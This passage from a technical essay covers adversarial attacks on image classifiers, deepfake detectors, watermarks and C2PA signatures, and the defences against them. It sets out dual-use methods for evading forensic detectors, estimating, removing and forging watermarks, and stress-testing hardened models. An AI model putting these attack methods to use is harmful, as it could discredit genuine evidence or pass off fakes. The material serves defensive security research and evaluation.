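| Change 40% of the pixels by one step in 255 | Full | 0.27 |
| Change every pixel by one step | Full | 0.0005 |
| Cover 1% of the picture with a visible patch | Full | 0.085 |
| Add one fixed noise pattern to the generator's input | Full | 0.17 |
| Build the attack on a different detector | None | 0.22 |

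A score near zero means the detector rates almost every fake as more authentic than almost every real photograph, which is worse for the user than guessing. For the last row, Carlini and Farid trained their own detector on a million pictures. Their detector made about three times as many errors as the target, but it was good enough to serve as a surrogate.

The target was also more fragile than a classifier of the same design that identified objects in photographs. That classifier's performance fell to chance only when the distortion was over 16 times larger. This makes sense because a forensic detector has to respond to faint signals that other classifiers don't need.

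Carlini and Farid also altered real pictures to make the detector classify them as fake. They had to change just under 7% of the pixels by one step to make the detector reject half of the real pictures, compared with 1% to make it accept half of the fakes. Someone embarrassed by a genuine photograph could therefore circulate a slightly altered copy and invite journalists to run it through a detector.

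Attacks on forensic networks don't always transfer, however. In 2019, Barni and co-authors tested networks that detect simple edits, such as resizing or smoothing, and most adversarial examples made for one network failed on another. The main exception was an attack on a smoothing detector, which transferred 82.5% of the time. Such attacks usually stop as soon as the surrogate, the network used to create them, misclassifies the image, so even a small difference between the two networks can make them fail. Li and co-authors showed in 2020 that an attacker can keep going until the surrogate misclassifies the image with high confidence. That raised the transfer rate to as much as 96.6% for smoothing and 64.4% for resizing, but it changed the picture somewhat more.

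Newer detectors have the same weakness. *Nearly Solved?* (2024) describes earlier attacks that cut the accuracy of the best detectors of their time by about 70% to 99.9%. It also describes attacks that got fake videos past detectors even after ordinary video compression. *RAID* (2025), a collection of 72,000 adversarial images made to fool seven detectors at once, also fooled detectors outside that group. Detectors can also fail without an attacker. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a set of fakes that had circulated online, the AUROC of open-source image detectors was 45% lower than on older test sets.

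One response is to check the content of a picture instead of its noise. For example, software can compare how a politician moves with how they move in genuine recordings, or check whether the buildings match the claimed city. Barni and colleagues consider such cues more robust than noise when a picture loses quality. These cues are also harder to alter by changing each pixel by one step, but they help only when the picture shows something an examiner can check.

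### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures, and 1% of the pictures it examines are fake. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged picture is fake:

P(fake | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 15%

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are fake, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 real ones. That is 495 false alarms, so only 90 of its 585 alarms are right. Carlini and Farid used the same 5% false alarm rate in their tests and called it high, given how rare generated pictures were.

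The same detector is much more useful where fakes are common. If half the pictures a fact-checker receives are fake, about 95% of the alarms are correct. For 90% of alarms to be correct when only 1% of pictures are fake, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. An operator therefore can't judge a detector by its advertised accuracy without estimating what share of the images it checks will be fake.

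A second detector can help. If both had these error rates and erred independently, a picture that both flagged would be fake about 77% of the time. But detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, for instance on pictures recompressed by a messaging app, so the real figure would be lower.

These calculations assume that forgers do nothing to avoid detection. One of Carlini and Farid's attacks reduced the detection rate to 0.1% while the false alarm rate stayed at 5%. If every forger used it, the detector would be 50 times as likely to flag a real picture as a fake one, so an alarm would be evidence that the picture was genuine. A clean result would be useless, because about 1% of the unflagged pictures would be fake, the same share as before the test.

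A missed fake can mislead a newspaper's readers or lead an insurer to pay a false claim. A false alarm can discredit an authentic photograph of a crime or lead an insurer to accuse an honest customer of fraud. Which error is more serious depends on the case, so using the same threshold for flagging fakes everywhere makes little sense.

### A watermark as a statistical test

A watermark lets the examiner look for a known signal instead of unknown traces. Barni and colleagues give the basic formula for hiding one bit b, which is either +1 or −1:

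y = x + b · w

Here x is the original picture, y is the marked one, and w is a secret pattern. If x is 224 by 224 pixels, it has 150,528 values (three per pixel), and w can be a random list of +1s and −1s of the same length. To embed b = +1, the software raises a value by one step where w has +1 and lowers it by one step where w has −1.

The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each remaining value by the matching entry of w, and averages the products. In a marked picture, the pattern multiplied by itself contributes exactly 1 to this score. The picture's own content contributes a random amount, because its values are as likely to meet a +1 as a −1. If they typically differ from the average by 50 steps, the size of this random part is about

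50 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.13

An unmarked picture scores close to 0 and a marked one close to 1. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector would wrongly find the mark in about one unmarked picture in 600,000 and miss it in about one marked picture in 1,000. No detector that looks for unknown traces has a false alarm rate nearly that low.

Compression adds errors that mostly cancel out in the detection score, so the watermark can survive it. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel lines up each value with the wrong entry of the watermark pattern w and brings the score back to about 0. Practical schemes therefore need a way to realign the image before computing the score.

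Better schemes also take the picture into account when marking it. For example, software could hide a 0 by rounding a value to the nearest multiple of 8, and a 1 by rounding it to the nearest midpoint between two multiples. A value of 101 becomes 104 for a 0 and 100 for a 1. The detector checks whether the value is closer to a multiple or a midpoint, so the picture's content no longer interferes with the message. A real scheme would keep the rounding rule secret and spread each bit over many values.

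Newer watermarks use neural networks to embed and detect the signal. The best known is Google DeepMind's SynthID. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reports that detectors can still find such marks after cropping, resizing, compression or a screenshot. Ordinary users do all of these things to pictures, and a mark that survives them may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

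### Removing a mark and forging one

An attacker who knows the secret pattern w can remove the simple watermark while barely changing the image. Moving just over 40% of the values back by one step brings the score from 1 to below 0.6, which is enough. Random changes to the same number of values would alter the score by only about 0.002. The attacker's changes add up because they all follow w, just as small changes that follow a linear classifier's weights add up and make the classifier fragile.

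An attacker who doesn't know the pattern w can estimate it from other marked pictures if a company puts the same pattern in everything it publishes. Averaging 10,000 unrelated pictures shrinks the differences between them from about 50 steps to about 0.5, while the pattern stays at 1, so the attacker could guess roughly 98% of its entries correctly. The company could prevent this by using many patterns, but a detector that tries 10,000 patterns on each picture has about a 1.6% chance of finding one by accident.

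An attacker can also destroy the watermark without learning what it is, by adding noise to the picture and having an image generator redraw it. The generator restores what a person would notice but isn't designed to restore the watermark. Some researchers responded by building the watermark into the picture's overall structure. *UnMarker* (2025), a removal tool that needs neither the secret key nor access to the detector, worked against these schemes too. Even the most resistant structural watermark it attacked remained detectable in only 43% of pictures.

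Forgery means copying a watermark onto a picture that should not have it. Quiring, Arp and Rieck point out in *Fraternal Twins* (2017) that anyone who can estimate a watermark can subtract it from a marked picture or add it to any other. Forgery takes less work with some newer schemes. Müller and co-authors showed in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025) that an attacker with a single marked picture and an unrelated image generator could transfer the mark to real photographs. They attacked research schemes, so their results don't give a forgery rate for SynthID or any other commercial product.

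If a watermark means "our AI made this", forging one can do more damage than removing one. Billions of pictures have no watermark, so a careful examiner draws no conclusion when a generated picture lacks one. A forged watermark can make the examiner confident of something false. A government could add one to a genuine photograph of a massacre and have an independent detector identify the picture as AI-generated. Someone could also add one to an illegal picture so that a particular company's model appeared to have made it. The false alarm rate of one in 600,000 would make the result more persuasive, although that rate covers only accidental detections, not forgeries.

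Removing a watermark does more harm than forging one when the watermark protects the owner's income. A film studio loses sales when a pirate removes the code that identifies whose copy leaked, although a forged code could still get an innocent customer accused. Anyone testing a watermark should therefore measure removal and forgery separately and decide which matters more for the intended use.

### What a signature proves

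A provenance record doesn't depend on faint signals in the pixels. The most common format comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The camera or editing program writes down statements about the picture, such as the time, the device and the edits.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the picture changes. (A perceptual hash is designed to do the opposite.)
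3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key.
4. The recipient's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks a certificate that links the key to a company or device.

The check fails if anyone changes a pixel or a statement after signing. An adversarial perturbation can't get around this, because the check doesn't use a classifier. A valid record proves that whoever controlled the key signed exactly this picture and these statements.

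A valid signature doesn't prove that the signed statements are true. A dishonest publisher can sign a false caption, and a thief can sign anything with a stolen key. In September 2025, Nikon suspended the signing service for one of its cameras after a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture from another camera. The cryptography had worked correctly, but the camera should not have signed that picture. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued.

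A person can also display a generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The signed record would be accurate about which camera took the photograph and when. The camera can make this trick harder by also signing a measurement of distance, because a flat screen lacks the depth of a real street. Software can look for the texture that screens leave in photographs, but an attacker can optimise a picture to get past this check, as with other forensic detectors. In 2020, Zhang and co-authors used a similar attack on a face check that tried to recognise photographs of photographs. They included the effects of the screen and camera in their simulation.

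Removing a record is far easier than forging one. ChannelNews' *AI Act* notes that exporting, converting, screenshotting or republishing a picture can discard its record, often unintentionally. A missing record is therefore no evidence of forgery, at least until nearly every honest source supplies one. For now, records help most when the recipient expects them. For example, a news agency that gives its photographers signing cameras can reject or investigate any picture that arrives without a valid signature.

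### The EU's marking duties

Article 50 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act now requires much AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. The duty falls on providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older systems had until 2 December 2026. Infostart confirmed on 3 December that the grace period for older systems had ended.

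Article 50 requires methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a technology, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026. According to ChannelNews, the code calls for at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because neither is sufficient alone. Metadata holds more information than a watermark but is easy to lose, while a watermark stays in the pixels.

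Companies and professionals who publish deepfakes have a separate duty to label them visibly. The law defines deepfakes as realistic AI-made or AI-altered pictures, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. Artistic and satirical works may use a less intrusive notice. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) adds that purely personal use is exempt, that nobody has to label content produced before 2 August, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July.

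These rules should make it easier to tell whether a picture is generated when its sender isn't trying to hide it. Suppose 10% of the pictures in circulation are generated and 80% of those keep a readable mark. The chance that an unmarked picture is generated is then about 2%, compared with 10% for all pictures. This helps a search engine label ordinary pictures, but it doesn't help detect a fraudster who removes the mark or runs a generator at home that doesn't add one, because that person's pictures would be unmarked anyway.

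### What multimedia security already knew

Much of this was known before anyone attacked a deep network. Watermarking researchers in the 1990s had to assume that a pirate would try to remove the mark. Barni and colleagues say researchers had learned by about 2010 that resisting random noise isn't the same as resisting a deliberate attack.

These researchers also knew that a public detector helps the attacker. Even if the detector outputs only "marked" or "not marked", the attacker can test the picture halfway between a marked and an unmarked one. Each test halves the remaining gap, so about ten tests locate the point where the output changes to within a thousandth of the original gap. If the detector is linear, the attacker can recover the whole secret pattern by finding as many of these points as the picture has pixel values. With 150,528 values, this would take about 1.5 million tests.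 Later methods extended the attack to nonlinear detectors.

Quiring and colleagues matched attacks on watermarks with attacks on machine learning. (They published a later version of this work in 2018 as *Forgotten Siblings*.) Removing a watermark by probing its detector corresponds to a query attack on a classifier, since both involve finding the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Estimating the watermark's secret pattern corresponds to copying a model through its answers. They also moved defences from one field to the other. A watermarking defence that tracks earlier queries hindered attempts to copy a decision tree, a simple type of model. Combining several different classifiers, an idea from machine learning, hindered attacks on a watermark detector. Limiting queries and recording past ones are lessons that clearly carried over between the fields.

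Secret keys carried over less well from watermarking to classifiers. Watermarking researchers follow a rule from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the method but not the key. A watermark's owner can choose from an enormous number of patterns, and knowing one doesn't help an attacker guess another. The maker of a road-sign classifier has much less choice, because the boundary between "stop" and "yield" has to follow what the signs look like. Anyone can train a similar classifier on similar pictures, which is why transfer attacks work without access to the original's weights. The assumption that the attacker knows the method did carry over, and it underlies adaptive attacks, which are designed around a known defense.

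Researchers also treated the contest as a game, in the mathematical sense. Suppose an examiner has time to check either the noise or the compression in each picture, and a forger has time to disguise only one of them. The examiner catches 20% of forgeries by checking the trace that the forger disguised, and 80% by checking the other. An examiner who always checks the noise will soon catch only 20%, because forgers will learn to disguise the noise. One who tosses a coin for each picture catches

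0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

whatever the forger does. The analysis ends the cycle of new attacks and new defences by finding the best that each side can do against the other. It requires a list of both sides' options and their results, however, and nobody can list every possible change to a photograph or compute how a deep network would respond to each. Random choices are still a common ingredient in defences, but they rarely come with a guarantee like the 50% here.

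Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, seemed to offer a more direct solution. Hiding a message in an image makes faint changes to many pixels, as an adversarial perturbation does. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, therefore adapted one of the oldest tests for hidden messages. The test predicts each pixel's value from its eight neighbours and measures the difference from the actual value. Most of these differences are small in an unaltered image, and a perturbation makes them larger.

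The filter was tested on handwritten digits altered with projected gradient descent. With a perturbation budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, it caught every adversarial example made for an ordinary network and never flagged an untouched digit. It did worse on attacks against a network hardened by adversarial training, catching 4.7% at a budget of 0.3 and 84.8% at 0.4. The hardened network resisted small changes and the filter caught large ones, so together they handled at least 96% of the pictures correctly at every budget.

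This is much weaker evidence than it appears. A budget of 0.2 allows changes of 51 out of 255 steps, which would be obvious in a photograph, and at 0.05 the filter detected nothing. Digits on a plain background are also far easier to predict than grass or hair. Most importantly, the attacks were designed to fool the network but not the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could keep the prediction gap small by adding it to the loss. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten detectors of adversarial examples in 2017 by designing attacks for each one.

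Schöttle and colleagues identify a difference that partly explains why the analogy between hiding messages in pictures and attacking classifiers has limits. People who hide messages create the whole set of altered pictures, and they succeed only if that set is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary pictures. Attacking a classifier is easier because the picture only needs to be misclassified, and it can be statistically unusual as long as nobody checks. Neural networks also made attacks easier, because the software that trains them routinely computes the gradient and because attackers gained a new method, poisoning the training data.

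### Perturbations as protection

The same techniques can protect people from unwanted analysis. In adversarial steganography, the sender of a hidden message uses a detection network's gradient to decide how to hide it. Suppose the message requires a pixel value of 100 to become odd. Both 99 and 101 would work, so the sender picks whichever lowers the network's score for a hidden message. Across thousands of pixels, these choices can make the network classify the picture as having no hidden message, while the recipient still reads the same text. The protection may not last, because whoever is looking for hidden messages can train a new network on such pictures.

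Barni and colleagues describe the square root law, which limits all practical schemes for hiding data in pictures. To avoid near-certain detection, a sender can increase the total amount of hidden data only in proportion to the square root of the number of pictures sent. Someone who sends 100 pictures can hide about ten times as much in total as in one picture, which works out to a tenth as much per picture. A sender who keeps hiding the same amount in each picture will eventually give an observer enough evidence to detect the hidden data.

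Artists use perturbations against companies that train image generators on their work. Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago, changes a picture slightly so that a generator trained on it learns a different style from the one people see. Nightshade, from the same group, is a poisoning attack that alters pictures so that a generator trained on enough of them will confuse one thing with another, such as dogs with cats.

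Anyone trying to defeat Glaze or Nightshade can study a protected picture for as long as they like. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reported that simple steps, such as enlarging a picture with standard software, greatly weakened the protection of Glaze and similar tools. *LightShed* (2025) applied the publicly available protection tools to ordinary pictures and used the results to train a network to recognise the added pattern and subtract it. It reported detecting Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. These tools may still deter someone who collects pictures carelessly, but they don't make it safe for artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept private.

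People can perturb a photograph before posting it to stop strangers from identifying their face. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2021) argues that this protection is weak because the photograph is altered only once, and the alteration has to defeat every recognition system built later. The operator of such a system can store the photograph and wait for a better model.

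Face shields also hinder people with a legitimate reason to check an identity. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *DIP-Watermark*, tried to solve this with a perturbation that is also a watermark. A social platform verifies a user's identity, then adds a personal code to each photograph the user uploads. The code is meant to make a stranger's face recognition software match the photograph to the wrong person, while the platform can read the code to identify the user. If an impostor submits the photograph to open an account, the platform can detect that the code belongs to someone else and refuse.

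The researchers report success against six face recognition models and two commercial services. They trained the shield to work on unfamiliar models and to survive common image processing, but a later model trained to ignore it could still recognize protected faces. The shield also gives the platform a register that links every protected face to a verified name. A user who fears strangers may accept this, but one who fears the platform, or a government that can demand its records, would be worse off than with no shield.

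## Choosing protections for the model, the image and the decision

Attackers can study a hardened model once it is in use, just as they can study a face shield on a posted photograph. But the model's operator can also protect the image on its way to the model and limit the damage when the model is wrong.

### Training the model on attacks

Adversarial training is the best-tested way to harden a model. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

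min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training software estimates it with projected gradient descent:

1. It takes a batch of training images and attacks each one for a few steps, using the network's current weights.
2. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.
3. It takes a new batch and attacks again, because the old perturbations no longer suit the new weights.

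Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes eleven gradient computations per round instead of one. The network also learns to resist the attack used in training, which may differ from the one it later faces. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns of this kind of overfitting and recommends testing with several attacks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' model classifies 44.04% of images correctly under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), classifies 73.71% correctly. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

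These scores don't measure how much ordinary accuracy a model loses when it is hardened. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. The last column below gives the average loss for the hardened models that had an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design.

| Images and budget | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Leader's accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost to hardening |
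|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The averages include old models, and newer ones lose less accuracy. On ImageNet, the mean ordinary accuracy of hardened models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Bunzel also points out that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. A buyer should ask how much accuracy a model loses on the buyer's own task, since the loss may be smaller for telling two kinds of X-ray apart than for naming a thousand kinds of object.

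Even the most robust networks fail on more than a quarter of images under changes that are hard to see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that robustness also doesn't make a network categorize images as people do, based on tests that included networks hardened against perturbations of up to 4/255.

### Proving that no small change will work

An attack can only show that a model is weak. If it fails, a better attack may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change of a given size can alter the model's answer for a particular image. *LiST* (2026) sets out how the two kinds of evidence fit together:

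certified accuracy ≤ true accuracy under attack ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

A model's proven accuracy under attack can be close to its measured accuracy. One model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard provably classifies at least 32.24% of images correctly when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and it classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which would make it useless in most products.

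Randomised smoothing gives better results for a different measure of change. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and takes the class that the network chooses most often. Suppose it chooses that class with probability p_A. For a given p_A, the worst case is a flat boundary at a distance R from the image, with the wrong class on the other side. Noise stays on the correct side of such a boundary with probability Φ(R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to p_A gives

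R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

If p_A is above one half, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the majority answer. The size of a change is its ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. For pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 give R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

That guarantee covers only small changes. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ordinary input, moves each value by about three-quarters of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Moving every value by four steps, as the ImageNet leaderboard allows, gives a length of about 6.1. The certificate doesn't even cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which gives a length of 1.73.

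Certifying images this way also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the standard method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and took over 1,500 GPU hours to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures, or nearly two minutes each. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the time by almost a factor of ten. Operators can avoid retraining their classifier by using a version described in *Beyond Classification* (2025), which adds noise to the picture, removes it with an existing image generator, and passes the cleaned picture to the classifier.

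*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) identifies the Lipschitz network as one alternative that performs about as well. Each layer is built so that a change in its input never produces a larger change in its output. If the top score exceeds the next by m, no change to the image shorter than m/√2 can reverse their order. Scores of 3.4 and 2.0 therefore give a certified radius of 1.4 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 0.99, which can be computed in one pass through the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

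### What a hardened model still lets through

None of these guarantees applies to stickers. PatchCleanser, a defence designed for this case, moves a mask over the image and classifies the masked image at each position. If the answers disagree, it adds a second mask to decide which answer to trust. It certifies an image by testing every pair of masks. If the network is right with all of them, no single patch small enough to fit under one mask can change the final answer.

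PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). On German road signs, it certified only 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another, according to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). Training the same networks on masked images raised those figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

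This is a large improvement with a small drawback, but the guarantee is narrow. The tested patch covered 2.4% of a square picture, which is about 12 centimetres wide on a stop sign that fills the frame. The guarantee doesn't cover several stickers spread across the sign. The test used digital patches and needed 666 passes through the network per image for 36 mask positions (36 single masks and 630 pairs). A car doesn't need to compute the certificate while driving, but the first round of masks alone would require 36 passes per image instead of one.

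Hardening the model also does not protect against injected videos, forged scans or files that hold two pictures, because the model's output is already correct for the pixels it receives.

### Why many published defences failed

A defence can stop an attack by hiding the gradient without fixing the weakness. Suppose the software rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, and the model looks almost perfectly robust in a naive test. The network is still as fragile as before, and an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, then apply it again when checking the result.

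RobustBench lists several defences whose scores were corrected in this way. Two of them, from papers accepted at leading conferences, score 0.28% and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Another scored 71.28% until the testers tried adversarial examples made for the model it was built on. Its score then fell to 64.20%, below the original model's 66.56%.

Standard tests can also be misleading. MeanSparse is added to already hardened networks to remove small variations in their internal values. Under AutoAttack, a standard test, every network below appeared more robust with MeanSparse than without it. An adaptive attack, which replaced MeanSparse with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, reversed that ranking for every network.

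| Hardened network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, current leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, fourth place | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, current leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The top model on the ImageNet leaderboard also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack. An adaptive attack might well lower that figure by two or three percentage points.

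*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which calls for adaptive attacks, varied attacks, and a check that each attack has run long enough. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, add that testers should disclose the limits on queries and computing power. In practice, a credible test goes in this order:

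1. Write down the attacker's goal, knowledge, point of entry and perturbation budget before choosing any attack.
2. Measure ordinary accuracy with and without the defence, on the same images.
3. Run a standard set such as AutoAttack. Three of its attacks use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, only tries random changes.
4. Look for hidden gradients. Accuracy should fall to zero when the budget is large enough to erase the picture, and it should stop falling as the attack runs longer. If random changes beat gradients, something is blocking the gradients.
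5. Design an attack on the complete defence. The tester includes any detector in the loss, averages over any randomness, substitutes a smooth function for steps like rounding, and tries examples made for the undefended model.
6. Count an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Two attacks that each work on 40% of images may together work on 80%.
7. Repeat the best attacks on the whole system, including its camera and decision rule.
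8. Pay someone who didn't build the defence to break it, and test again after every change to the model.

Most suppliers stop at step 3. An operator who can afford only one more step should choose step 5, because the defences above failed there.

### Protecting the image and its path

The case for multimedia information security starts with attacks that succeed even when the model answers correctly. If a fraudster can replace the picture, improving the model won't help, and ordinary security tools handle replacement better than machine learning does. The operator can sign the picture when the camera creates it, decode it once and share the result, and secure the links between the machines that handle it.

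Signing images helps most when the operator controls the camera or scanner. A hospital that signs scans in the scanner and checks the signature in the radiologist's viewer would detect a tumour or a perturbation added in between. A bank can have its own app take the applicant's picture and sign it with a key held in the phone's secure hardware. This protection is weaker because a fraudster owns the phone and may find a way to feed the app a false signal before it signs. A platform that accepts pictures from anyone can't require signatures without turning away most of its users.

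Using a single decoder costs less and is an option for everyone. When an image arrives, the software blends any transparent areas with a fixed background, drops gain maps and other extra layers, and writes the result to a new file. The model, the reviewer and the public all receive that file instead of the original. Users lose transparency and HDR, which won't matter for a bank but might for a photography site.

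Resizing also needs a precaution, because the model usually gets a smaller copy of the picture than the reviewer sees. If the software shrinks the picture by plain averaging, the 16 original pixels that are combined into each small pixel count equally. To darken a small pixel by 160 brightness steps, an attacker must darken those 16 by an average of 160 steps, which anyone looking at the large picture would notice. The reviewer's screen can also show both copies side by side.

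Securing a link means encrypting and authenticating its traffic, so that a device like the one Mirsky and colleagues hid in a hospital can't read or change scans. The same applies to the cable or network between a security camera and its recorder.

| Attack | Does hardening the model help? | Does protecting the image path help? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation in an upload | Partly, within the budget | Only if a trusted device signs at capture |
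| Two pictures in one file | No | Yes, with a single decoder |
| Injected video | No | Partly, if the phone can vouch for its camera |
| Scan forged inside a hospital | No | Yes, with signatures from the scanner |
| Pattern on a road sign or shirt | Partly | No |
| Forged identity card held up to the camera | No | No |

The main objection, shown in the last two rows, is that a camera can sign an accurate picture of a doctored stop sign, and every machine along the way can pass it on intact. For cars and surveillance, where the scene is the easiest thing to attack, protecting the image's path does not reduce the main risk.

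Checking that an image file hasn't been altered on its way to the model is still useful, even though an attacker can alter the physical scene instead. A physical attack has to survive printing, the camera lens and changing light, so it succeeds much less often, and it leaves evidence in a public place. The checks also keep working when the operator changes models. I would put them ahead of any hardening of the model for uploads and scans, but well down the list for road signs.

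### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the model and safety as a property of the system around it. A system with a fragile model can still be safe if something else in the system catches the model's errors or limits the harm they cause.

A second sensor can confirm an obstacle that the camera misses. Radar, for example, doesn't respond to a printed pattern. How much this helps depends on how the car combines the two sensors' reports. Suppose an attack fools the camera 90% of the time and the radar 10%, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attack that hides a real obstacle has to fool both and succeeds 9% of the time, but an attack that creates a false obstacle succeeds 91% of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, hiding an obstacle succeeds 91% of the time and creating a false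 one 9%. The designer has to decide whether it is worse to miss a real obstacle or brake for a false one. Radar can't read a speed limit, so for signs the second source would have to be a map.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that some carmakers, such as Tesla, leave out radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and rely on cameras. They also warn that combining sensors can amplify an error instead of correcting it, and radar and lidar can be attacked too.

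**Consistency over time.** Remembering a detected sign, as most of the commercial cars did, makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Requiring several consecutive detections has the opposite effect, so neither rule alone fully protects against both.

**Query limits.** Attackers do much worse without feedback from the model, as Zeeshan and Satti found with their hidden-instruction images. Operators can limit attempts per person, return only "accepted" or "refused", and ask for something hard to replace, such as a payment card, before answering. These measures don't stop a transfer attack that works on the first attempt.

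**Human review.** Reviewers can overrule a classifier fooled by a small perturbation, but they seldom spot a well-forged scan. Random audits also let them estimate how common attacks are. If reviewers check n randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, the true share of attacks is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one input in 10,000 is an attack, they need 30,000 clean results, which takes 500 hours at a minute each. The estimate may be too low if reviewers fail to recognise some attacks.

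Delaying an action can keep it reversible. A bank can hold the first transfer out of a new account for three days, and an AI agent can draft an email without sending it. There are no good measurements of how much such delays save, but their effect is easy to include in a budget because they reduce the loss from each successful attack.

### When hardening is worth the lost accuracy

An operator can compare a hardened model with an ordinary one by adding up the expected cost of errors per input. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, c_a the cost of an error caused by an attack, and c_n the cost of an ordinary error. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost to hardening, and s the share of attacks that still succeed on the hardened model. Assume that every attack succeeds on the ordinary model. The expected costs are

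ordinary model: c_n · (1 − p) · (1 − A) + c_a · p

hardened model: c_n · (1 − p) · (1 − A + z) + c_a · p · s

Setting them equal and cancelling the errors that both models make leaves

c_a · p · (1 − s) = c_n · (1 − p) · z

The left side is the saving from attacks that now fail, and the right side is the cost of new mistakes on honest inputs. Solving for z gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting:

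z = (c_a / c_n) · p · (1 − s) / (1 − p)

Take a bank with a million applications a year, of which 100 contain an adversarial perturbation, so p = 0.0001. A false account costs it $2,000 and a mistake with an honest applicant $20, so c_a = 100 · c_n. If 30% of attacks still succeed, s = 0.3 and

z = 100 × 0.0001 × 0.7 ÷ 0.9999 ≈ 0.007

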